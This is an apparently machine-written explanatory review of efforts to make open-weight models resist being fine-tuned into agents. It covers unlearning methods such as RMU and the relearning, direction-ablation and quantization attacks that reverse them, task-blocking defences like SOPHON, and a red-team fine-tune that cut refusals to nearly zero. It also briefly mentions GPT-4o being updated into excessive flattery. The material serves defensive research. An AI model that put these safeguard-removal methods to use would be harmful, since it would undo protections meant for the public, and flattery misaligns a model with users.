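# Designing open models that resist being trained into autonomous agents

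## How a released model becomes an agent, and what resisting that would require

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and a copy of them is a working copy of the model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, distinguishes open-weight release from fully open-source software and from remote access, where the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests to them. By 2025, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million models.

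An agent is a model run in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a command to run on a computer, receives the result, and continues towards a goal over many steps. A tool answers a question or drafts text, and a person decides what to do with it. Some researchers who worry about losing control of AI would permit powerful tools and forbid or postpone powerful agents. But anyone who downloads a tool's weights can keep training them, so it stays a tool only if training it into an agent is expensive or fails. Almost nobody has built a safeguard against such training. The closest work is on keeping open-weight models from learning about bioweapons or complying with harmful requests, and most of the evidence about resisting training into agents comes indirectly from that work.

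### Tool-only proposals and open release

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023, latest version March 2025), calls for closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. Aguirre calls what remains Tool AI. The chapter *Engineering the future* counts the Go-playing program AlphaGo (capable but narrow) and small language models (general but weak) among the least troubling systems. Systems with two of the three properties, such as a strong, general question-answerer without autonomy, are more useful and riskier.

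In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates how probable a statement is, given the evidence. They break agency into affordances (the scope for acting on the world), goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another) and intelligence. They argue that removing any one of these would mitigate most of the risk of losing control. The Scientist AI has intelligence but no goals, and it can affect the world only through the probabilities it outputs.

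Publishing the weights would undercut either plan, as their proposers acknowledge. Aguirre expects that users could remove the built-in safety measures from any powerful system released for general use and modification, and he concludes that public release needs strong restrictions. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do and having outside software carry out the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues from Bengio's institute LawZero, proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous by itself, under certain assumptions about how the training behaves. The proof covers goals that might arise inside the model during training, but it excludes deliberate misuse and does not rule out using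 the predictor inside an agentic system, so someone who holds the weights could still add goals from outside after training.

On its own servers, a developer can use a filter or a second model to check every output before it has any effect. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running a downloaded copy can trivially switch such safeguards off. The developer also cannot take the copy back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A lasting safeguard must therefore be in the weights and survive further training, a property known as tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues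 think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so they see the practical aim as making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

Withholding the weights would avoid the problem, but most countries cannot train advanced models themselves. Gomes argues that restricting open weights without a supervised alternative pushes users towards informal channels and foreign providers, where oversight is minimal. A tool-only open release might avoid both problems.

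### The route from base model to agent

Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), teaching it to predict each one from those before it. The resulting base model can continue text but has had no training in chatting, following instructions or acting. Bengio and colleagues note that suitable outside software can put even such a model to goal-directed use. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports that developers typically pretrain on stretches of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and that the text contains almost no records of agents at work.

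Many developers of coding models now add a large middle stage of training, called midtraining. Singhal and colleagues midtrained for up to 500 billion tokens, using sequences of 256,000 tokens, long enough to hold a whole software repository. About two fifths of their mixture came from pull requests, which are proposed code changes and the discussion around them. Whole repositories made up a fifth, and text repeated from pretraining made up another fifth. Only a tenth consisted of trajectories, which record an agent's thoughts, actions and observations, but this tenth drew on more than a million trajectories containing 30 million tool calls.

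Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples, which for an agent are trajectories. Singhal and colleagues train the model to reproduce only the agent's side of each trajectory, including its tool calls. The model reads the tools' replies but is not trained to produce them.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself and training makes the attempts that score well more likely, so nobody has to write example solutions. This works best on tasks with checkable results, such as coding, where software can run the model's code against a set of tests. If every attempt fails, there is no successful behavior to reinforce, so developers usually give the model a warm start, a short round of SFT that gets some attempts to succeed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes RL on competitive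 programming problems and on finance tasks where the model has to search company filings, extract the evidence and use tools.

Ordinary software, called a scaffold, lets a model act as an agent by executing the model's actions and feeding the results back. The scaffold can be very small. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes one whose core is 100 lines long. It prompts the model for an action, runs the command it finds in the reply, returns the output and repeats until the task is done. The only tool is a command line. The model does not need function calling, a special format for requesting tools, because the scaffold picks the commands out of plain text. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in software projects, uses this loop to compare language models on the 500 human-checked tasks of its Verified set. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls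 the surrounding software necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, so the competence itself has to come from the model's weights.

A developer who left out midtraining would do little to deter someone who wanted to turn the model into an agent. Singhal and colleagues gave one copy of the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 100 billion tokens of midtraining and another copy none, then put both through the same 100 billion tokens of SFT. The midtrained copy solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified, and the other solved 59.7%.

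That much SFT takes a lot of hardware, but much smaller efforts can also produce capable agents. *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, presents a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that solves 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Generating the trajectories and training on them cost $2,000 in total, or 40 GPU-days. Ai2 published the code and 200,000 trajectories. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B for a wider range of work and tested it on seven benchmarks, ranging from terminal use to healthcare and finance. Its data, pipeline and models are also public. All of its fine-tuning starts from Qwen3 models, so it cannot show how much of the final skill came from Alibaba's earlier training. A model deliberately kept away from agentic training might cost more to convert.

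### Attackers and their budgets

How much resistance a model needs depends on who is trying to modify it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open release must cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) defined an adversary with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning (RL) infrastructure, the means to collect specialised data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, the OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss-120b further with RL, giving it a web browser for biology and a terminal for hacking challenges. RL that rewarded compliance cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero, while the model's scores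 on a science benchmark held up. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Few adversaries are that well equipped. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a safety regime from a security regime. In the safety regime, nobody is attacking, and resistance is meant to prevent accidental misuse, such as when a company unknowingly weakens a safeguard by fine-tuning a model on its own documents. In the security regime, there are motivated attackers with varying skills and budgets.

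A defence that stops only accidental training probably covers fewer people with agency than with bioweapons. Hardly anyone wants a model that can design a pathogen, but many people want an agent for ordinary commercial reasons and will follow a published recipe to get one. They mean no harm, but they are deliberately training for agency, so this defence will not stop them.

Papers on resistance mostly measure the difficulty of an attack in training steps, where one step is one update of the weights from one batch of examples. Steps are easy to count, but Casper and colleagues caution that thousands of them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Difficulty can also be measured in tokens, the amount of text the attacker has to process, or in compute, the amount of arithmetic, expressed in GPU hours or money. It also depends on the data and human effort required. Casper and colleagues are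 unsure whether obtaining data is a meaningful bottleneck for attackers in general, but the public trajectory collections suggest that it is not one for agentic training.

The usual upper limit is the cost of training from scratch, since beyond that an attacker gains nothing by starting from the protected weights. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who could afford this, as well as those who could distill the model by training a new one on its outputs. Safeguards could make fine-tuning much more expensive before reaching this limit. Compute grows roughly in proportion to tokens for a model of fixed size, and the Lightning experiment used 100 billion tokens of SFT, a tenth of what NVIDIA used in a single earlier stage of that model's training. That stage itself began from a pretrained model. A safeguard would have to raise SERA's $2,000 cost 500-fold to reach even $1 million.

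Existing open agents also set a lower limit on when resistance is useful, and this limit may matter more. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Super both as a base model and as a finished agent, along with training recipes. Anyone who finds a tool-only model hard to convert can download an agent instead. Resistance therefore makes a difference only if the protected model is clearly more capable than existing open agents, or if every developer follows the same rule. Wallace and colleagues reasoned similarly about gpt-oss, giving extra weight to what its release would add to the open models people could already get.

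### Four conditions for immunization

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) provides a standard vocabulary for judging such defences. The defender chooses a dataset $D$ of harmful examples, a measure $f$ of how harmful the model's output is, and a maximum acceptable level $\phi$. A model counts as immunized against training on such data if it meets the conditions of resistance, stability and generalization. A fourth condition, trainability, is optional.

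A model is strongly resistant if $f(M_t, D) \le \phi$ for any number of training steps $t$, where $M_t$ is the model after $t$ steps. It is weakly resistant if exceeding $\phi$ takes more steps than the attacker has the resources to run. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can push any model past $\phi$, only weak resistance is possible.

For agency, $f$ would be something like the success rate on long tasks with tools, and $\phi$ would lie somewhere between the scores of a useful coding assistant and a competent agent. The definition assumes that the model starts below $\phi$. This is easy to arrange for virology but much harder for agency, because a model that writes good code and follows instructions may score fairly well with only a hundred lines of scaffolding. The framework also covers only SFT. Rosati and colleagues (2024) leave RL to future defences, although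 developers rely heavily on RL to make agents.

Stability requires that the immunized model do harmless tasks about as well as the original. The paper recommends testing this with standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A tool-only model would need harder tests, including writing code, following detailed instructions and reading long documents, because a defence that blocked agency by damaging those skills would fail the stability requirement but might still score well on MMLU.

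The attacker will not use the defender's examples, so the protection has to generalize both to fresh data of the same kind (in-domain) and to other kinds of harm (cross-domain). Agentic training can vary in many ways, so a defence built against coding trajectories would also have to withstand web-browsing trajectories, the format of another scaffold, and RL with no trajectories supplied. Singhal and colleagues mixed traces from more than ten scaffolds because traces from a single scaffold transfer poorly to others, and a defence trained on one format could easily be just as narrow. In other domains, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that existing methods overfit to the attacker they simulate, and that changing the data, the learning rate or the starting weights substantially weakens their protection.

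Trainability means that harmless fine-tuning still works, in about as many steps as before. Rosati and colleagues (2024) make this condition optional, since a model that nobody can train is certainly protected, but they warn that people who want to do harmless training would then push to undo the defence. With open weights, one person who succeeds can upload the result for everyone else. Trainability is hardest to preserve when the defence targets agentic training, because legitimate users will want to fine-tune a coding tool on their own repositories, or an assistant on long support conversations, and both kinds of data look much like agentic training data.

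Current tests are far from measuring resistance to agent training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) measures resistance with harmful instructions from the BeaverTails dataset, and trainability with movie-review sentiment, news topics and grade-school arithmetic. None of these datasets contains a tool call. The paper's method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

### Where the boundary of agency lies

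All four conditions depend on the defender being able to specify the restricted task, which later training must be unable to teach. Existing safeguards specify it with data. A developer who wants a model ignorant of virology can train against virology papers or leave them out of training, and most users will never notice. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out an entire scientific domain can produce comparatively durable safeguards. They leave open whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, such as offensive hacking with defensive cybersecurity.

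A model's ability to act as an agent is hard to separate from its other abilities. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and web research, reports that fine-tuning on agentic data alone produced a worse agent than mixing in general instruction data. The paper's explanation is that acting well depends on following instructions, reasoning and knowing the subject. A model meant to be only a tool needs these abilities too.

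The Lightning experiment offers some hope that part of what makes a model an agent may be separable. Singhal and colleagues also midtrained a copy on everything except trajectories. After the same SFT, it solved 60.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.7% for the copy without midtraining and 63.5% for the copy whose mixture included trajectories. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, including trajectories raised the score by 6.6 points. Trajectories evidently teach something that repositories and pull requests do not, and Singhal and colleagues name multi-step tool use, testing one's changes and recovering from failures. A developer could withhold that part and still have a good coding tool. Unfortunately, it is also the part that an attacker can most easily put back, since SFT alone brought the copy without midtraining close to the others. The ability to read a large codebase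 and change it correctly is harder to put back, but it is what makes a coding tool worth releasing.

A defender who instead defined the restricted task by its form, as a long alternation of actions and observations on any subject, would also restrict ordinary programming help that the model is meant to give. A programmer who copies a command from a chat window, runs it and pastes back the error message produces the same alternation by hand. RL makes the restricted task even harder to define, because the attacker trains the model on programming exercises with tests rather than on a dataset of forbidden answers. An honest user would choose the same exercises to make the model better at programming.

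## Removing knowledge after training, and how quickly it returns

A developer who has settled on a restricted task could train the model as usual and then try to remove the unwanted ability before release. The main attraction of this approach, called unlearning, is that it may take only a few hundred extra training steps, whereas retraining without the offending data means repeating pretraining. Most of the safety research on unlearning concerns knowledge rather than skills, chiefly knowledge useful for bioweapons and hacking. This research is relevant to agency because researchers have tried hard to bring the removed knowledge back. Rosati and colleagues call these relearning attacks the best-developed setting for studying resistance to training.

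### How RMU scrambles a model's activations

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the usual reference point for removing knowledge from a trained model. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which later layers build on. RMU fine-tunes the model so that the activations in one early layer become noise when the text concerns a forbidden subject and stay the same otherwise.

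The developer needs two collections of text. The forget set $D_f$ resembles what the model should lose, such as virology papers or hacking guides from GitHub. The retain set $D_r$ is harmless text, in this case from Wikipedia. The developer also draws a random direction $u$, keeps it fixed, and trains the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h'(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h'(t) - h(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

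Here $h(t)$ is the original model's activation at token $t$ in the chosen layer, and $h'(t)$ is the activation of the model in training. The term with $c$ pulls the activations on all forbidden text towards the same large, meaningless vector. The term with $\alpha$ penalises any change in the activations on harmless text. For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$. They changed weights only in that layer and the two before it, and tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates. An earlier version, CUT, steered the activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but the direction turned out not to matter. CUT worked by making the activations too large for later layers to process.

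To measure the result, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to write. The questions cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge rather than the dangerous knowledge itself. Random guessing would score 25%. RMU cut Zephyr's score on the biology part, WMDP-Bio, from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on the general exam MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Scores on closely related MMLU subjects fell much further, from 52.4% to 25.9% in introductory virology and from 65% to 45% in computer security.

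CUT seemed to remove the knowledge, but the appendix to Li and colleagues' paper reports that fine-tuning on the hacking texts restored the lost performance. Before fine-tuning, simple classifiers called linear probes did little better than chance at reading the answers from the treated model's activations. An automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a safeguard, broke an untreated model in under 50 steps but still produced gibberish after 2,500 against the treated one. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the benchmark, *The WMDP Benchmark*, described unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", but the paper limits its claims for the method to models that stay on a developer's servers.

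### Attacks that brought the knowledge back

Within months, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) examined the internals of the RMU version of Zephyr in a note titled *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. On hazardous prompts, the activations suddenly grew at the targeted layer, and the model answered a question about drug-resistant influenza with the word "The" and a run of blank lines. They estimated the direction of the injected noise by comparing the model with the original, then blocked the model from adding anything to its activations in that direction. Without any training, the model became coherent again and recovered about 71% of its lost performance on WMDP-Bio and 45% on the cybersecurity part. They thought the remaining gap reflected some deeper unlearning, perhaps because RMU had made neurons that once carried the knowledge produce noise instead, but their tests of this were inconclusive.

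In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of what not to say, and with ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous questions but leaves the knowledge in place. They fine-tuned each protected copy of Zephyr on between 5 and 1,000 examples. Ten examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the forbidden material, raised the RMU model's score on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the unprotected model's 64.4%. The same ten examples brought the refusal-trained model to 57.0% and the NPO model to 52.7%, and a thousand fully restored all three. Removing noise directions layer by layer restored the RMU model to 64.7% without any training, and deleting 0.9% of its weights raised it to 54.0%. NPO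 resisted recovery best, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

Ten harmless examples can hardly have taught the model virology. Larger relearning attacks are harder to interpret, because an attacker who trains on forbidden text may be teaching the knowledge again rather than recovering it. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this difference in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They collected facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If unlearning had removed the information, the retraining should not have helped the model with those 157 facts.

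Retraining an unlearned model on some of the removed facts restored most of its accuracy on the others. Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The ratio was at least 88% for RMU and two other methods, on historical dates, on MMLU subjects and on a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The dates came back even when they applied RMU strongly enough to wreck the model's general performance. As a control, they trained a model on some invented birthdays and tested it on unseen ones. It reached only 31.2%, so training on some birthdays does not teach the others.

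Deeb and Roger found an exception when they taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them. Two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, but RMU did not. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, although they tested only one such dataset. Models also learn some agentic skills late, through SFT, so these might be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, but an attacker can repeat that fine-tuning.

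Some unlearned models recover their knowledge when someone merely compresses them. Quantization rounds a model's weights to a coarser scale so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and people who run open-weight models do it routinely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after rounding to four bits. These averages cover methods that also try to preserve the model's usefulness. The texts were news articles and Harry Potter novels rather than weapons literature. The rounding rule shows why it happens. For a block of weights $w$ and $N$ bits,

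$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

With four bits, the rounding step $\Delta$ is an eighth of the largest weight. Unlearning methods make small changes to protect the rest of the model, so most changed weights round to the same value as before, and compressing the unlearned model gives nearly the same result as compressing the original. Zhang and colleagues reduced this effect by unlearning with larger updates to selected parts of the network, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

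*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later tested methods for suppressing biological knowledge against a wider range of attacks, five that worked through the prompt and six that tampered with the model itself. At least one attack succeeded against every method, and fine-tuning was especially effective. A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, returned to the attack that removes one direction. This restored much of the lost biology score for RMU and 64% of it for NPO, but produced no confirmed recovery for gradient difference (GradDiff), which trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. The methods evidently hide knowledge in different ways, so one that withstands a particular attack may fail against another.

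### Ten defences at five learning rates

By February 2026, Rosati and colleagues had compared ten published defences under the same attack. They fine-tuned each protected model until it scored 60% on WMDP-Bio, at five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Most of the defences are unlearning methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B. RepNoise adds noise to harmful representations, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The table gives the average number of steps this took over three runs, for eight of the defences and the unprotected model, at four of the learning rates. If a model was still below 60% after 510 steps, the table gives its final score instead.

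| Defence | Starting score | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | only 56% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | only 47% | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | only 51% | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | only 46% | 73 | 43 | 63 |
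| GradDiff | 22.7% | only 44% | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | only 31% | 126 | 66 | 66 |

SimNPO, a variant of NPO, gave much the same results. The tenth defence was a separate model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data, and it took 126 steps at the highest rate. The unprotected Llama model began at only 48.2%, so the attack restored what unlearning had removed and then raised the score above the original. Even the unprotected model needed between 10 and 93 steps to reach that higher score. The protection a defence provides is therefore the difference between its row and the top one, usually a few dozen steps. Casper and colleagues put the cost of thousands of steps at tens of dollars, so the added cost is trivial.

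The learning rate strongly affects how durable a defence appears. At $10^{-6}$, RMU survived all 510 steps and TAR hardly moved from its starting score. At five times that rate, RMU fell in 40 steps and TAR in 126. Very small steps slow every attack, including one on an unprotected model, so testing only at a low rate can easily make a weak defence look durable. The best rate for an attacker also differs between defences. NPO fell fastest at $10^{-5}$ and GradDiff at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, so no single rate is a fair test of them all. Real attackers can make several short runs at different rates, discard those that fail or damage the model, and keep the best. Deeb and Roger had already searched extensively over learning rates and training lengths, and they recovered as much accuracy from a model protected with RepNoise as from the original.

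Rosati and colleagues used the comparison to introduce their own method, SpecDef. It makes the released weights hard to train further with gradient methods, rather than trying to erase knowledge more thoroughly.

### Distilling the model into a fresh network

The best defence against relearning attacks so far is to move the model's permitted abilities into a different set of weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an idealised form of unlearning, in which they trained a model that had learned something unwanted to imitate one that had never been trained on it. The model imitated the other closely, but a little fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back. A model's weights can therefore retain an ability that no longer appears in its behaviour.

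The result changed when Lee and colleagues distilled the unlearned model into a network that started from random weights. The new network has no hidden ability to begin with, and the teacher's outputs show little of the ability it suppresses, so the student learns the teacher's behaviour without the hidden ability. Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so they proposed a compromise called UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then trains that copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. Adding more noise destroys more of the hidden ability, but restoring the model's other abilities then takes more compute.

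On language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting produced models as robust as those retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and did so with 60–80% of the compute that retraining needs. It also improved robustness on WMDP.

UNDO loses most of unlearning's appeal because the developer has to complete the original training and then most of another training run. A developer who knows before pretraining what the model should lack could leave that data out instead. UNDO makes more sense for a developer who already has a trained model, or who cannot label a whole pretraining corpus, because it needs labels for only 0.01% of the data. The arithmetic result is more encouraging for removing agency than another result on factual questions would be, because arithmetic, like agency, is a skill rather than a list of facts. But the student model also learns whatever abilities the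 teacher still shows, including the coding and instruction-following that agents rely on.

### Looking up what the weights have lost

Even perfect removal from the weights would not keep knowledge from a model that can search the web. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make Qwen-3-4B, a small open-weight model, unlearn facts about public figures, then tested it both alone and inside an agent scaffold with external tools. They scored each reply by how much of the reference answer it contained. One method, NPO, lowered the model's score on the forgotten facts from 57.7 to 44.6 without tools. With tools, the unlearned model scored 68.6, higher than the original without tools and not far below the original with tools, which scored 74.6. On questions about copyrighted books, NPO cut the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised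 it to 29.8.

Chen and colleagues then used RL to train the model not to search for forgotten material, while rewarding useful tool calls on other questions. This lowered the NPO model's score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5. Their adversary chooses the tools and writes the prompts but does not retrain the model. Someone with the weights could retrain it, and fine-tuning has repeatedly undone learned behaviours of this kind.

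This makes removing knowledge a poor substitute for removing agency in a tool-only release. A model whose knowledge of virology has been removed may regain much of it if it can still plan searches, read papers and combine what it finds. A model without agency is less likely to gain it by reading, because reading about persistence will not necessarily make it recover from its own mistakes across a hundred actions.

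### What this predicts for agentic skill

None of these experiments tried to make a model forget how to be an agent. The nearest example is ToolDelete, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues mention, which tries to make a model forget a particular tool. Still, the evidence gives good reason to distrust a developer who trains a capable agent, suppresses its agency and releases it as a tool. A low score on SWE-bench would show only that the model does not act competently as released. RMU similarly lowered a model's WMDP score on virology, and training on ten harmless examples nearly reversed the effect. If agentic skill behaves similarly, an attacker might need only a few trajectories, or perhaps ordinary coding conversations, to revive it. A company fine-tuning the model on its support logs could do so by accident. It would be safer never to train the model as an agent than to suppress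 the skill afterwards.

A first report that a model resists agentic training also warrants strong skepticism. RMU passed its early tests because linear probes and jailbreak prompts were the wrong attacks, and several later defences looked strong only at a low learning rate. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses an old measure, WMDP accuracy, to evaluate its new method on hazardous knowledge, and on its larger models compares the method only with RMU. A convincing test of resistance to agentic training would let outside attackers choose their own data, learning rates and training methods, including RL.

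Deeb and Roger's test requires items where learning one does not help with the others. They note that it therefore cannot cover skills such as coding, where practice on one problem improves performance on the next. If a model that had unlearned agent skills recovered them after training on a few tasks, it would be hard to tell whether the skills had been hidden or taught again, though the attacker would regain them either way.

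A skill is also harder than knowledge to remove without damaging related abilities. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove Zephyr's knowledge of law, its score on the law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Coding, debugging and following instructions are at least as close to agency as jurisprudence is to law. RMU also depends on the model distinguishing forbidden text from other text, and an agent's trajectories look much like ordinary programming help.

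Recovering a quiz score may be much easier than recovering a working agent. Łucki and colleagues found adversarial prompts that restored most of the RMU model's multiple-choice score but did not necessarily enable it to hold a conversation. Small deficits add up over long tasks. If a task takes 50 actions and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each action right 99% of the time succeeds on 61% of tasks, while one at 97% succeeds on 22%. The gap would be smaller for real agents, which can correct some of their mistakes. Still, an attack that recovers nine tenths of a skill might leave a noticeably worse agent.

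Agentic training also costs far more than restoring a model's ability to answer quiz questions. SERA's $2,000 would pay for a huge number of attacks on RMU. But an attacker would pay that $2,000 even with an unprotected model, so a defence should be credited only with the cost it adds. In the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, attacks on the eight defences in the table took two to seven times as many steps as attacks on the unprotected model when each attack used its best learning rate. If the same multiples applied to SERA, which nobody has tested, the bill would rise to between $4,000 and $14,000.

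## SOPHON and other models built to fail when retrained

Unlearning suppresses what a model knows but leaves it able to learn, so a few dozen training steps can often reverse it. Other defences try to block the learning itself. The developer looks for weights that work normally on permitted tasks but cause training on the restricted task to either stall or wreck the model. A tool-only model built this way would write good code as released, but if someone trained it on agent trajectories, it would stay a poor agent or become useless.

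### From non-transferable learning to task blocking

An early form of the idea was meant to stop customers from using commercial models for purposes they hadn't paid for. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained models to work on authorised data and fail on other data. Their method, NTL, restricts the model only as delivered. When Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, fine-tuned an NTL model on images it was supposed to fail on, the model's accuracy rose from 10% to 84% in 20 epochs (passes through the training data), about the same as an unprotected model's.

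Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, started from the assumption that adversaries would eventually get hold of the weights. They defined task blocking as making a model so costly to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch. The cost can be in data or in compute. For data, they measure how much the released weights $\theta$ help an attacker who has $n$ examples, compared with random weights $\theta^r$:

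$$A_n(\theta) = P_n(\theta) - P_n(\theta^r)$$

Here $P_n$ is the best performance on the harmful task that the attacker can reach from the given weights, using those $n$ examples and any fine-tuning procedure they have the resources to try. If $A_n$ is zero or below, pretraining gives the attacker no advantage.

Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates the attack during training. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that this fine-tuning ends with a high error. Henderson and colleagues tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies with the pronouns replaced by "they". The model had to identify each person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. An attacker who made 50 attempts to find good training settings did about as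 well starting from the blocked model as from random weights. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to withstand attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

Henderson and colleagues assumed that the developer knows the harmful task in advance and has data for it, and they tested only attackers with little data. They note that when data is easy to get, even a randomly initialised model may learn the task, so a defence has to increase the compute that training requires instead. They left this to future work. Agentic training falls under the untested case because hundreds of thousands of trajectories are public.

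### How SOPHON works

Deng and colleagues took the same approach to larger vision models and named the goal non-fine-tunable learning. Their method, SOPHON, starts from an ordinary trained model and repeats four steps, 800 times in the default setup:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the restricted task for 50 updates. The learning rate and batch size vary at random between rehearsals, and some rehearsals replace the model's final layer.
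2. After each update, test the copy on other examples of the restricted task.
3. Change the original weights so that the rehearsed fine-tuning goes worse.
4. Train the original weights on the permitted task, to repair any damage.

The third step uses a fine-tuning suppression term, which adds up the results of all the tests:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FTS} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_{i,k}\, \mathcal{L}_{\alpha}\left(f^{k}_{\vartheta} \mid \phi_i, \mathcal{T}_i\right)$$

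Here $f^k_\vartheta$ is the copy after $k$ updates under fine-tuning strategy $\phi_i$, $\mathcal{T}_i$ is the test data, and $\gamma_{i,k}$ is a weight. The fourth step uses a normal training reinforcement term, $\mathcal{L}_{NTR} = \mathcal{L}_{\beta}(f_\theta \mid \mathcal{O})$, which is the usual error on a batch $\mathcal{O}$ of permitted data. An exact version of the third step would have to trace how each original weight affects all 50 updates of the copy. SOPHON uses an approximation that requires less computation because it leaves out the second derivatives.

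The obvious choice for $\mathcal{L}_\alpha$ is cross-entropy, the standard error measure for classifiers, which the developer would then maximise. This is unstable because of how its gradient behaves. A gradient gives the change in error for a small change in each number the model uses, and training takes larger steps where the gradient is larger. For the model's raw score $z_i$ for class $i$, the gradient of cross-entropy is

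$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}}{\partial z_i} = \hat{y}_i - y_i$$

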